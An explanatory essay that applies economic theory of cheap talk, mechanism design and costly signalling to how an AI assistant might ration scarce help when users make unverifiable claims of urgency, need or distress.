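# Eliciting truthful reports of urgency, need and feelings when an AI assistant must ration help

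## When an assistant must act on claims it cannot check

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude sometimes controls access to things in short supply, such as a stronger model, a member of staff, an early appointment or a refund. It often has little evidence of who needs them beyond what people say about themselves, for example that the matter is urgent, that they are in pain or that they can't cope. Some people exaggerate, and others play down a real emergency. Nurses, benefits offices and insurers faced this problem long before chatbots existed, and economists have developed a body of theory about it. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions*, a public explanation of the 2007 economics award, gives the example of well-insured workers who claim to be sick in order to work less.

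A post on LessWrong, a forum with many readers in AI safety, proposed when GPT-5 was ChatGPT's default model that free chatbots should have a tool for passing a conversation to a smarter model now and then, with instructions to use it when the real-world stakes are high. The examples were a user asking whether to go to the emergency room, a user having a break from reality, and a user drafting actual legislation. The author argued that most of the good or harm a deployed model does lies in a small and detectable subset of its conversations, so the extra computation should go there.

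A commenter asked what would stop users from lying about the stakes. One reply was that a made-up emergency makes the answer worse, because the model responds to the emergency instead of what the user wanted. Another was that a rate limit on escalations would limit the harm from abuse.

The first reply holds when the stakes are part of the question. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet and invents a heart attack will get advice about heart attacks. The reply fails when the stakes can be added to a real request. A critic in the thread gave the example of a user who wants a good job application and adds that they will kill themselves if it fails, which changes the priority of the task but not the task itself. The critic worried less about the computing cost than about people making a habit of such claims. They expected prompting guides to start telling people to describe their mental health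 as terrible, and thought that routinely pretending to be unwell might do real damage. The guides could keep giving this advice even if the model had learned to ignore it. Someone else doubted that many users would bother, since a dollar of credit on a site that resells model access buys the better answer without a lie. Neither had figures, but the critic thought that only technical people would do that and that plenty of others would rather lie.

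Evidence supports one part of the proposal, that software can pick out such conversations with little extra computation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions* (2025) tested probes, small classifiers that read the internal activations a language model already produces as it answers, and found that as few as 32 examples from the setting where a probe would be used improved it significantly. But these probes respond to whether a conversation is about something grave, so a well-told invention can trigger them too.

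### What is scarce, and what anyone can check

Ordinary computation has become less scarce since that exchange, at least for text, although OpenAI first restricted it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that in December 2025 the company stopped automatically switching free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan to a reasoning model for harder questions. Then OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced unlimited text chats for both groups in August, on the smallest model of the current family, with a "Think" button that users can press for harder questions without justifying the request. Limits remained on file uploads, image generation, voice and the research and coding tools, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026), a guide to the free plan.

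OpenAI rations its stronger models by price. By October 2026, its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) listed GPT-6 Luna for free and Go users, GPT-6 Sol for the higher plans, and GPT-6 Astra for the "Pro" reasoning option. (OpenAI's routing of distressed users is a separate practice, covered later with other assistants in public use.) Rationing by price removes the incentive to lie about need because it ignores need, so a person with chest pain and a free account gets Luna.

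Better chips don't relieve the scarcity of other things an assistant may hand out, such as support staff's time, early clinic appointments and refunds from a limited budget. Misreporting is also a problem outside conversation. *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (2025) considers a planner that reassigns GPUs, rides and mobile health units over time based on users' reports. In its simulated game of 1,000 rounds, a standard method that adjusts its internal prices to the latest consumption created a predictable loop, which self-interested users exploited by misreporting, and resources went to the wrong places.

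How bad this gets depends partly on whether anyone can check the claim, and here claims differ a good deal.

A deadline can be checked later. If a student says that an essay is due at midnight, the course page or the next morning will show whether it was. But later checking only discourages false claims from people who will still be around. Clinic staff who know their patients can remember who has raised false alarms, whereas a chatbot user can open a new account.

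Checking a symptom takes time. A nurse with a thermometer can check a claim of high fever in a minute or two, but the nurse's time may be what is scarce. An assistant that sees only text cannot take a temperature.

Nobody can check a feeling directly, whatever their resources. Despair can show in sleep, speech and conduct, but a person can despair without showing these signs, or show them without despairing. Feelings still matter, and a rule that counted only checkable claims would exclude people whose need is a feeling. Real pleas also mix checkable and uncheckable claims. In the LessWrong example, anyone could look up the job applicant's closing date, but not the applicant's state of mind.

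### A hundred users and ten places

The *claimant* is the person who asks for help and describes their own situation, and the *allocator* is whoever decides, whether that is an AI assistant, a nurse, a caseworker or an agency. The claimant's *private state* is the fact that only the claimant knows, such as how urgent the matter is (game theorists say "type"). Game theorists call a statement about it *cheap talk* if it requires no sacrifice to make, binds no one and can't be verified. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that such statements affect what everyone gets only indirectly, through the listeners who act on them.

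Suppose an assistant can help only 10 of 100 users, and exactly 10 of the 100 have urgent needs. Help is worth 10 to an urgent user and 1 to a routine one. If everyone tells the truth, the assistant helps the 10 urgent users, and the total value is 10 × 10 = 100.

If everyone else is honest, Dana, one of the 90 routine users, gets nothing by saying that her case is routine, because the urgent users fill all ten places. If she says that it is urgent, the assistant has 11 claims for 10 places and draws lots, so she has a 10/11 chance of a place worth 1 to her. The lie gains her about 0.9, but the ten urgent users together lose about 9. She may never know about their loss, and the other 89 routine users have the same incentive to lie.

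Suppose all 100 users claim urgency and a lottery allocates the ten places. Each place has a 1/10 chance of going to an urgent user, for whom it is worth 10, and a 9/10 chance of going to a routine user, for whom it is worth 1. The average value of a place is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so the ten places yield 19. On average, only one of the ten urgent users gets help.

In this second outcome, called *pooling*, claimants in different states say the same thing, so the allocator learns nothing from their statements. The assistant could have skipped the question and drawn lots among all 100 for the same 19. The honest outcome is *separation*, in which claimants in different states act differently, so the allocator can tell them apart. A rule is *incentive compatible* if no claimant gains by misreporting under it. "Help whoever says it's urgent" is not incentive compatible, because Dana gains by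 misreporting.

Between the two extremes, if m of the 90 routine users claim urgency, the expected total is 10 × (100 + m)/(10 + m). One liar reduces it from 100 to about 92. Ten liars reduce it to 55, and so do more than half the damage that all ninety could do. Farrell and Rabin think people lie less in practice than game theory suggests they should. That helps, though perhaps less than one would hope, because the scheme can work badly even when most users are honest.

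The harm from exaggeration also depends on the number of places. With 100 places nobody has a reason to lie, and with only one the total loss is small. In this example the gap between honesty and universal exaggeration is widest, at 81, when there are just enough places for the urgent users. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a more elaborate model, in which a planner shares out relief supplies in sequence, without payments, based on recipients' own reports of need. In its numerical results, ignoring strategic reporting led to substantial losses, particularly when resources were neither very scarce nor plentiful.

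### Two ways to be wrong, and people who ask for too little

An assistant can disbelieve true claims as well as believe false ones. Suppose all 100 users in the same example are honest, but the assistant has decided that "urgent" is just what people say, so it ignores the word and draws lots. The total is 19, the same as when a gullible assistant deals with liars. Partial suspicion does less harm, but still a lot. If the assistant wrongly turns away three of the ten urgent users and gives their places to routine ones, the total is 73.

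Those figures count only the places. They don't measure how being disbelieved affects someone in real distress who told the truth, or whether that person will ask again.

Some users understate their urgency. Suppose that three of the ten urgent users call their problem routine, as some people do when they describe symptoms in online forums, and that everyone else is honest. The seven who report their urgency get places at once. The other three places go by lottery to the remaining 93 people, only three of whom are urgent. The expected total value falls by about a quarter, to about 74, even though nobody tried to gain at another's expense.

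A claimant may understate a symptom on purpose, for fear that being thought ill will lead to a bill or a call to the authorities. Farrell and Rabin allow for speakers who want the listener to believe the opposite of the truth. Or the claimant may not know that the symptom is serious, so there is no lie to deter. A rule that makes claims of urgency harder to make will discourage some exaggeration, but it may well also keep more of these people from speaking up.

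### Promises, and what a rule can achieve

In economics, a *mechanism* is a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. The Nobel Prize page attributes this definition to Leonid Hurwicz, one of the 2007 laureates. An important part of it is *commitment*, which means that the allocator announces the rule before anyone sends a message and keeps to it afterwards, even when breaking it would look better at the time.

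An unpleasant rule for the 100 users shows why. The assistant announces that nobody will get help if more than ten people claim urgency. If everyone else is honest, Dana no longer gains by lying, because hers would be the eleventh claim and would close the service, so she gets nothing either way. Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no one can do better by changing only their own behaviour, and the total is 100.

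But if eleven claims do arrive, at least ten are probably genuine, and a decent allocator would rather draw lots and save about 92 than refuse everybody. If users expect that leniency, the threat won't deter them, and Dana has the same incentives as before. If they don't expect it, one careless claim loses the whole 100. The rule also has a second equilibrium, in which everyone claims urgency because everyone else does, and no one gets anything. The Nobel Prize page mentions the general problem that a mechanism with one good equilibrium may also have worse ones. The scheme also needs an allocator who knows that exactly ten users are urgent, which no real service knows.

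Commitment also matters to claimants who admit that their problem is routine, because they are trusting the allocator not to punish the admission. If an assistant invites people to be frank about how long they can wait, then quietly moves those who are frank to the bottom of the list, people will stop answering frankly once they find out.

If the assistant can commit to a rule, the *revelation principle* lets us work out what any rule could achieve by considering only incentive-compatible ones. It holds that whatever outcome self-interested people produce under any arrangement, including ones with questionnaires, follow-up questions or appeals, some incentive-compatible rule produces the same outcome with everyone telling the truth. This is so however much people lie under the original arrangement.

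*Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) gives a short proof that adds a trustworthy mediator to an arrangement in which people lie. The mediator hears each person's true state in confidence, works out the lie that person would have told, applies the old rules to that lie and delivers the result. Nobody gains by deceiving the mediator, who already tells the best available lie for them. If someone could gain that way, they could also have gained under the old arrangement by changing what they reported, which is impossible in equilibrium.

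So to find the best that any arrangement can do, it is enough to look at the rules under which people do best by being honest. But giving people a reason to be honest can mean losing some of the possible benefits. In Myerson's example, a seller values an object at either $0 or $80 and a buyer values it at either $20 or $100. Each value is equally likely, and each person knows only their own. Splitting the difference between the two stated values would give a seller who values the object at $0 a reason to lie, because they would expect a profit of $45 from claiming $80 and only $30 from honesty. The best rule that treats the two sides alike and keeps both honest has to let about one in nine worthwhile trades fall through.

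In the example of the 100 users, suppose that each user's chance of help depends only on what that user says, since a chatbot usually deals with one conversation at a time. Suppose also that users can claim anything without effort or penalty, care only about getting a place, and lie whenever that improves their chance. By the revelation principle, we need to check only rules under which users do at least as well by telling the truth as by lying. Under such a rule, saying "urgent" must give an urgent user at least as good a chance as saying "routine", and saying "routine" must give a routine user at least as good a chance as saying "urgent", so the two chances must be equal. With ten places for 100 users, each chance is then at most one in ten, and the total is at most 19.

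A cleverer interview can't solve this problem, because the argument applies to every interview. An allocator facing such users needs something besides what they say. The rate limit from the LessWrong thread is a modest example, since someone who uses an escalation on a job application may not have one left for chest pain.

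## What free talk can reveal in theory

The users in the last example cared only about getting a place, so nothing they said could help the assistant choose among them. Many real claimants are less single-minded. A person with a spreading rash may want to see a doctor sooner than a triage nurse would arrange, but not want an ambulance. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that when talk is free and nobody can check it, someone like this can convey a rough category but never an exact figure. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof and supplied a correct one in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, so the theorem stands.

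### A claimant who wants a little extra

The usual version of the model puts urgency on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The claimant knows the true value, t. The allocator chooses a level of help, a, and wants it to match the urgency, so its loss is (a − t)². The claimant wants help at t + b, where b is the claimant's bias, so the claimant's loss is (a − t − b)². With b = 0.1, a user whose urgency is 0.3 wants the help that the assistant would choose for a user it knew to be at 0.4.

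Even a small bias rules out exact, truthful reports. If the assistant took numbers at face value, the user at 0.3 would report 0.4. If it learned to subtract 0.1, the user would report 0.5. Each correction leads to a bigger exaggeration, until the claims reach the top of the scale.

Free talk can still reveal which of a few broad categories a user's urgency falls into. Suppose the assistant offers two categories, "low" and "high", and sets the help for each to match the average urgency of the users who pick it. Users just below the boundary must prefer "low" and users just above it "high", so a user exactly on the boundary must be indifferent. That user's favourite level of help, the boundary plus b, is therefore midway between the two levels offered. If the lower category has length L and the upper one length U, those levels are L/2 below the boundary and U/2 above it. So L/2 + b = U/2 −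 b, which gives U = L + 4b. The same argument applies to any two neighbouring categories, so each category is 4b longer than the one below it.

The N categories must fill the whole scale, which has length 1. Their lengths are L, L + 4b, L + 8b and so on, which add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1. Since L must be positive, N categories are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

With b = 0.1, that expression is 0.4 for two categories and 1.2 for three, so there can be at most two categories. From 2L + 0.4 = 1 we get L = 0.3. Users below 0.3 pick "low" and get help at 0.15, and users above it pick "high" and get 0.65. The user at 0.3 would like 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both levels.

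An assistant that knows nothing gives everyone 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. The two categories reduce this to 0.031, and claimants gain just as much on average. But the "high" category covers 70% of users, so someone at 0.95 gets the same 0.65 as someone at 0.35. The bias that everyone shares therefore leaves the people in the most serious trouble with less help than they need.

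A smaller bias allows finer categories. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the maximum number of categories for several biases: seven at b = 0.01, four at 0.04, three at 0.08 and two at 0.12. At b = 0.25 the condition fails even for two categories, and free talk conveys nothing. A user at 0.1 with this bias wants 0.35, which is still a modest request, so the bias doesn't have to be extreme for free talk to fail.

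A smaller bias does not guarantee that talk will convey anything. If the assistant ignores what users say, they have no reason to choose their words carefully, and if they choose carelessly, the assistant is right to ignore them. This equilibrium, in which talk conveys nothing, exists at every value of b, so the model gives only an upper limit on what users can convey.

For stoics, who want less help than the allocator thinks right, b is negative and "low" becomes the vague category. With b = −0.1, the split comes at 0.7 and the two answers are 0.35 and 0.85. A stoic's admission that things are bad is therefore precise, but "I'm fine" could mean any value up to 0.7. Mixing stoics with exaggerators can reduce the assistant's loss. Suppose half of users are stoics and half are exaggerators, with biases of −0.1 and 0.1, and the assistant can't tell which is which. Two categories still work,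 with answers of 0.26 and 0.74. Exaggerators switch to "high" at 0.4 and stoics at 0.6, and the assistant's average loss is about 0.026, slightly less than with either group alone.

Letting users set their own level of help can work better than asking them what they need. With b = 0.1, each user takes 0.1 too much, a squared loss of at most 0.01, which is less than the 0.031 from the two categories. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) cites a result by Dessein that, in this version of the model, handing over the decision is better whenever free talk could convey any information. OpenAI's "Think" button hands over the decision in this way, since users don't have to justify using it. This approach suits a resource that can stretch when everyone takes a bit extra, but not a fixed supply such as ten places for a hundred users.

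### When every claimant wants the same answer

Claims of need are often harder to believe than Crawford and Sobel's model implies. The claimant in their model is biased but wants help only up to a point. A user who wants a refund or a stronger AI model usually has no such limit and would like more whatever their true situation.

*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) studies senders of this kind, who care about what the receiver does but not about the facts. Everyone knows what such a sender wants. All the messages a sender uses in equilibrium must bring the same payoff, because if one brought more, the sender would always send that one. When help varies only in amount, the same payoff means the same amount of help, so the assistant gains nothing by asking. In the paper's example, a think tank with one reform to promote advises a lawmaker, and neither can do better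 than with no information.

Strength of feeling doesn't change this. A user with chest pain wants the early appointment far more than a user with a mild cough, but when talk is free, both will say whatever is most likely to get it, which leads to pooling, as with the hundred users.

Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, found the same thing in bargaining. A buyer of any type would send the message that brings the lowest price, so a sophisticated seller ignores the message. They proved that with one buyer, one seller and one good, any number of rounds of free talk leaves both sides with payoffs they could have had without it.

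The outcome improves a little when the assistant can offer more than one kind of help. The two-reform version of Lipnowski and Ravid's example can also describe a help desk. A user's problem is equally likely to need a billing clerk or an engineer. Whatever the problem is, the user values the clerk at 1, the engineer at 2 and staying with the assistant at 0. The assistant hands a case over only if it is at least three-quarters sure of picking the right person, so without information it hands over no cases.

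Now suppose that users who need an engineer always ask for one, and that users who need the clerk ask for the clerk two times in three and for an engineer otherwise. Every request for the clerk is genuine. Three in four requests for an engineer are genuine, so the assistant does equally well by granting or refusing them, and it grants half. Users get 1 for certain by asking for the clerk and an even chance of 2 by asking for an engineer, so nobody gains by changing their request.

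The more ambitious request keeps some credibility only because the assistant often refuses it, so half the people who really need an engineer don't get one. The equilibrium also depends on everyone randomising in exactly the right proportions, which the public is unlikely to do.

### Ranking one's own requests

A person who ranks one of their own requests higher has to rank another lower. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007) showed in *Comparative cheap talk* that this can make a ranking believable when ratings are not. In their example, a professor who would call every student excellent can still credibly tell an employer which of two students is better.

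Suppose a user, Omar, wants a contract checked and a bug fixed. The urgency of each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, independently of the other, and the assistant gives each request attention equal to its expected urgency. If the assistant asks Omar to rate their urgency, he will give both the maximum. The assistant will disregard his ratings and give each request 0.5.

If the assistant asks him which request is more urgent, he has to choose. The larger of two such numbers averages 2/3 and the smaller averages 1/3, so the assistant gives 2/3 to the request he names and 1/3 to the other, for a total of 1 whichever he names.

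Suppose the contract's urgency is 0.9 and the bug's is 0.4, and that attention is worth its amount times the urgency. A true ranking gives Omar 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3, or about 0.73. A false one gives him 0.57, and two useless ratings give him 0.65. A true ranking is better for him whenever the two urgencies differ, because a false one moves a third of a unit of attention from the more urgent request to the less urgent one. With a true ranking, the assistant's average squared error on each request falls from 0.083 to 0.056. Omar would still like full attention for both requests and wants to exaggerate each as much as before, but he can't exaggerate both when he is asked only to rank them.

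Chakraborty and Harbaugh's theorem requires that extra attention be worth at least as much to the claimant when a request is more urgent, and that the allocator also want to give more attention to more urgent requests. The requests must look alike beforehand and matter equally to both sides. Then the claimant's ranking is credible, however much they would exaggerate the urgency of each request. With many independent requests, a full ranking reveals nearly everything about how urgent each one is. For nine requests like Omar's, the expected urgencies, from most to least urgent, are 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1.

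The method fails if Omar's preferences don't follow urgency. He may want the bug fixed first because he enjoys that project, whatever the contract's deadline, and then he'll always rank it first. If the assistant knows that he slightly favors that project, it can allow for this when interpreting his ranking. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that such small asymmetries generally leave the ranking informative. Larger asymmetries often make it uninformative.

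*Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, a later paper by the same economists, Chakraborty and Harbaugh, has a more optimistic result. It proves that a speaker can always make some credible comparison, however lopsided the speaker's preferences are, if those preferences don't depend on the facts and the listener knows them exactly. In its example, a news network wants its audience to take two scandals seriously but cares four times as much about one of them. The audience barely reacts when the network plays up that scandal but reacts strongly when it plays up the other. The two reactions are worth the same to the network, so it has no reason to mislead.

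But the listener has to know the factor of four. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) cites a proof by Diehl and Kuzmics that no informative equilibrium in this class of games survives slight uncertainty about what the speaker wants. Levy and Razin, in *Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, find that when the conflict of interest is large, informative equilibria depend on assumptions that must hold exactly. Chakraborty and Harbaugh reply in part that communication survives if speakers with unusual preferences are rare enough. An assistant dealing with strangers is unlikely to be able to calibrate its reactions this finely, so asking for comparisons between similar requests is probably safer than correcting for a bias it has guessed.

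For rationing, the more serious limit is that a ranking compares one person's requests with each other and not with anyone else's. If all of Omar's requests are urgent, his ranking looks the same as that of a user with two trivial errands. Chakraborty and Harbaugh give the similar example of an analyst whose ranking of shares reveals how each compares with the rest but not where the market is heading. Omar could also pad the list by inventing eight trivial errands. If the assistant believes in them, his real request rises to the top of nine and gets 0.9. Rankings are therefore most useful for dividing help that a person is already due, such as an hour with a caseworker.

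People with a single request can still make comparisons within it, for example that they would rather wait for a human than get an instant answer from a chatbot. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser give the example of a dealer with one car. Before learning the car's colour and price, the buyer can say whether they prefer red or blue, and has nothing to gain by lying. Stating the preference raises the dealer's expected profit from $8 to $9 and the buyer's expected gain from $0.50 to $2, but telling the dealer how much they were willing to pay would have been worthless.

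### Shared interests and repeated dealings

Sometimes the wrong treatment hurts the claimant. A person who invents chest pain at a hospital may spend the evening attached to a heart monitor while nobody looks at the sprained wrist they came in with. Suppose, in the example of the hundred users, urgent help is worth 10 to an urgent user and −1 to a routine one. Dana then has no reason to claim urgency, because she and the assistant want the same thing. The assistant can believe everyone and reach the full 100, even though claims are still free and no one can check them.

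This works when triage changes what happens to the claimant, but less well when it changes only how soon it happens. Someone with a mild cough who gets an appointment tomorrow instead of next week receives the same treatment earlier.

Even a selfish user has a reason to protect their credibility if they expect to return. Suppose a user comes back regularly and one visit in ten is urgent, with help worth 10 on those visits and 1 on the others. If the assistant believes the user's claims, an honest user gets help only on urgent visits, which is worth 1 per visit on average. If the assistant no longer believes them, the user has a one-in-ten chance of getting help by lottery on each visit, which is worth 0.19 per visit. A user who lies on a routine visit gains 1 that day but, if the assistant finds out, loses 0.81 on every later visit. If the assistant discovers every lie, a user who expects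 at least two more visits is better off being honest. If it discovers only one lie in ten, the user has to expect more than twelve.

Lipnowski and Ravid credit Margaria and Smolin (2018) with a general result of this kind, a "folk theorem" for long relationships in which what the sender wants doesn't depend on the facts. Folk theorems show that sufficiently patient people can sustain many cooperative outcomes by threatening to stop cooperating.

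Such threats are weaker when both sides would later prefer to forget the past, as when someone the assistant has stopped believing develops chest pain. A claimant who foresees this has less to fear from lying. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) considers only arrangements that the two sides would not want to renegotiate in this way. It finds that when the sender always wants more, greater variation in the underlying state benefits the sender and hurts the receiver. It also assumes that both sides can essentially see each other's whole strategy after every round. No assistant learns that much, and it may never learn whether a claim about a feeling was true.

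An honest user whom the assistant wrongly marks as a liar loses 0.81 per visit, the same as an actual liar, and cannot recover the loss by talking.

### When lying has a price

The discussion so far has assumed that lying has no direct downside for the liar. Kartik adds one that grows with the size of the lie. It may be a penalty after an audit, the effort of faking evidence, or a dislike of lying, which laboratory experiments have measured. Nearly everyone then claims to be worse off than they are, but the claims still carry information, and the allocator expects the exaggeration and marks them down.

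Suppose b = 0.25, a value at which free talk conveys nothing, and suppose that overstating one's urgency by x lowers one's payoff by 0.5x², half as much as receiving help that is off by x does. Kartik's formulas then give the following pattern.

| True urgency | What the user claims | Help received |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| anything above about 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

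Users below 0.46 get exactly the help the assistant thinks is right for them. Users above 0.46 all make the same maximum claim and get the average for their group. The assistant's average loss is about 0.013, compared with 0.083 when lying carries no penalty.

A stronger deterrent to lying raises the cut-off but never eliminates the group at the top. Each user has to claim more urgency than users with slightly less urgent problems do, so that the assistant can tell them apart. Because the scale has a maximum, the users with the most urgent problems can't all do this.

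People who speak plainly do badly when everyone else exaggerates. A user at 0.40 who reports 0.40 gets help at about 0.12, because the assistant assumes they are exaggerating too. A user at 0.9 who plays it down to 0.5 gets help at 0.18. Kartik points out that this is why people keep inflating their claims even though doing so is a burden and deceives nobody. An allocator that discounts every claim by the usual amount will be right on average but badly wrong about people who never learned to exaggerate or refuse to.

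The cost needed to make talk informative depends on the model. In Kartik's example, with a cost of kx², talk conveys nothing once the bias b reaches k + 0.25, so a tiny cost doesn't help against a large bias. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) instead assumes that every type of sender wants more cooperation from the receiver. Free messages again convey nothing in that model, but an arbitrarily small cost makes messages somewhat informative, provided that the cost differs between types.

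Kartik also shows that a chance of meeting a gullible listener works much like a cost of lying. A claimant who wants 0.1 extra and expects the listener to take numbers literally will overstate by exactly 0.1, because a bigger lie would bring too much help. This restraint disappears if the claimant can never have too much help.

Language models show the same restraint when they make the claim. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the true state, a bias and the payoff rule, and had each write a message to a receiver. The models mostly reported the true number plus their bias. With a bias of b = 0.12, their messages averaged 0.815 on a scale of information from 0 (none) to 1 (everything), while the best equilibrium allows 0.183. The average excludes one model that often broke the message format. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating.

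Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made hardly any difference. But when the researchers told them how many categories the equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct category in 20% to 99% of their messages. So these models can play the strategic game but mostly don't without such a hint. If people have AI agents write their requests for help, those requests may be more informative than the theory predicts, at least until users learn what to tell their agents.

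### Which claims are really free

Whether the pessimistic results apply to a claim depends on what the claimant would want if the assistant knew everything, and on what consequences they face for making the claim.

Someone who asks whether their chest pain is an emergency generally wants the right answer. There is no direct penalty for a false description and an assistant can't check it, but b is close to zero, so there is little reason for suspicion. The danger is that they misjudge the symptom, or play it down because they fear a bill, in which case b is negative. An assistant that assumes they are likely to exaggerate gets the direction of the error wrong.

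A refund is close to the opposite case. Nearly everyone would want the money whatever happened to the parcel, so an unsupported story of hardship is weak evidence even when it is true. But the seller can check the delivery record and the payment, so little of the claim may rest on the customer's word alone.

Requests for a stronger model fall in between. If the stronger model takes longer to answer, a user with a quick question may prefer the weaker one, so the choice is informative. But if the stronger model is just as fast, everybody wants it, and the assistant learns very little from a user's account of how much depends on the answer.

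The same words can belong to any of these cases. "I really need this today" is helpful when a user is asking which pharmacy is open, but close to worthless when the user is demanding a place in a queue. An assistant that learned to trust all claims of urgency equally would trust them too much when users want a place in the queue and too little when they ask questions like the one about the pharmacy.

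The job applicant who threatens suicide if the application fails is the hardest case, because the threat is not quite free talk. The assistant may respond by stopping work on the application, asking about the applicant's safety or giving the number of a crisis line. Someone who made the threat up would find this a nuisance, perhaps enough of one to discourage the threat. Someone who meant it may be relieved, or may dread the response so much that they say nothing next time. Whether the response helps the assistant tell the two apart depends on which of them minds it more.

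## How costs can separate urgent from routine claims

Suppose the assistant with ten places and 100 users makes anyone who claims urgency fill in a tedious form. Help is still worth 10 to each of the ten urgent users and 1 to each of the 90 routine users, including Dana. If filling in the form is as bad as losing 1, Dana gains nothing by claiming urgency, while an urgent user still gains 9. The urgent users take all ten places, and the total is 100 minus the 10 they lose on the form, or 90, compared with 19 under free talk.

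Users show their need by being willing to fill in a form, so the assistant doesn't have to read it. Filling in the form is a *costly signal*, an action that is less of a burden, relative to its benefit, for people in real need.

The economist Michael Spence developed this idea in 1973 for job applicants. In his example, some workers are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1, but the employer can't tell them apart. An amount y of education costs the better workers y/2 and the others y. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else, so either kind of worker gains 1 in pay by qualifying. The weaker workers won't get the education if the requirement is above 1, and the better ones will if it is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates them, even if the education teaches them nothing. Raising the requirement within that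 range only makes the better workers worse off, so it is best to set the lowest requirement that still separates the two groups.

Spence's workers all gain the same amount from the qualification but find it more or less hard to get. The 100 users find the form equally tedious but gain different amounts from it. One condition covers both cases. If help is worth v to someone and each minute of effort costs them c, they will put up with at most v/c minutes. The *single-crossing condition* requires this maximum to be higher for people in greater need. (The name comes from a graph. Draw the combinations of effort and help that one person finds equally good, do the same for a needier person, and the two curves cross only once.)

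In *Comparison of Screening Devices*, Yang, Dworczak and Akbarpour (2024) point out that a person's choices about a burden depend only on this ratio, so a burden can reveal nothing else. An exhausted person with an urgent problem can make the same choices as a relaxed person with a trivial one. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies the same logic to AI agents that advertise their own reliability. Free messages can't separate reliable agents from unreliable ones, but a credential can if only reliable agents find it worth getting.

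In Spence's example, the person with the private information acts first. In Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz's 1976 model of insurance, the other side does. An insurer that can't tell safe drivers from risky ones offers full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low one. Safe drivers expect few accidents, so they choose partial cover, while risky drivers pay for full cover. Economists call this *screening*. An assistant that announces "fill in this form for priority" is screening, and a user who sends a detailed symptom diary without being asked is signalling. Both methods need single crossing to hold in order to separate urgent from routine claims.

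### When a lottery beats an ordeal

In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) used the word *ordeal* for a burden that people must bear to get help and that benefits no one else. In their example, a benefit is worth 100 to one applicant and 10 to another, so an ordeal with a burden of 11 deters the second applicant and leaves the first with a net benefit of 89. They suggested that the demeaning tests and tedious procedures in many welfare programmes may sort applicants in this way.

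They also discussed a case in which the ordeal fell on the wrong person. Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, would cover a little girl with viral encephalitis only if she stayed in hospital, although she preferred to be at home and hospital care was more expensive. President Reagan had the requirement waived. Nichols and Zeckhauser didn't object to the exception, but they thought the rule might still make sense on average, because most people in great medical need would rather be in hospital.

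An ordeal does much more damage when routine users also want the help badly. Suppose the help is worth 8 to them instead of 1. The form now has to impose a burden of about 8 to keep Dana away. Urgent users still get all the places, but each keeps only 2 of the 10 the help is worth to them, for a total of 20. A lottery without a form gives each place an average value of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, for a total of 82.

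If help is worth w to a routine user, the ordeal yields a total net benefit of 10 × (10 − w) and the lottery yields 10 + 9w, so the lottery is better when w is above about 4.7. In this example, compromises such as a shorter form that only improves a user's odds yield totals between these two.

Hartline and Roughgarden (2008), in *Optimal Mechanism Design and Money Burning*, worked out a more general rule with computer systems in mind that can't charge their users but can slow them down or make their machines do pointless calculations, as some anti-spam schemes do. With one place and two users, such a system can deter the less needy user by imposing a burden equal to what the place is worth to that user. If the place is worth 10 to one user and 1 to the other, this leaves a net benefit of 9, while a coin toss gives 5.5 on average. If it is worth 10 and 8, the burden leaves 2 and the coin toss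 gives 9. The coin toss is better whenever the larger value is less than three times the smaller.

With many users, whether to impose a burden depends on how need varies among them. As the burden rises from zero, the least needy give up first. The *hazard rate* is the share of those remaining who give up with each small increase in the burden. Hartline and Roughgarden proved that a lottery with no burden is best if the hazard rate never falls as the burden rises, and that full screening is best if it never rises. Full screening gives the places to the neediest, and each of them bears a burden equal to what help is worth to the neediest person who misses out.

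Imposing a burden on people who ask for help can benefit users less than a lottery would, because recipients gain only the value of the help minus the burden of getting it. Suppose the value of help is spread evenly between 0 and 10 across users, and there are places for a tenth of them. A lottery gives an average benefit of 5 per place. Keeping everyone but the top tenth away requires a burden of 9. Those who still ask value help at 9.5 on average, so they gain an average of only 0.5.

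Now suppose most needs are small and a few are huge, with the share of users whose need exceeds v equal to 1/(1 + v)². The average need is 1, so a lottery gives an average benefit of 1 per place. A burden of about 2.2 deters all but the neediest tenth of users, whose average need is about 5.3, leaving them an average benefit of about 3.2 each after the burden. If the hazard rate rises over some levels of need and falls over others, the best scheme can combine a few tiers of burden with a lottery within each tier.

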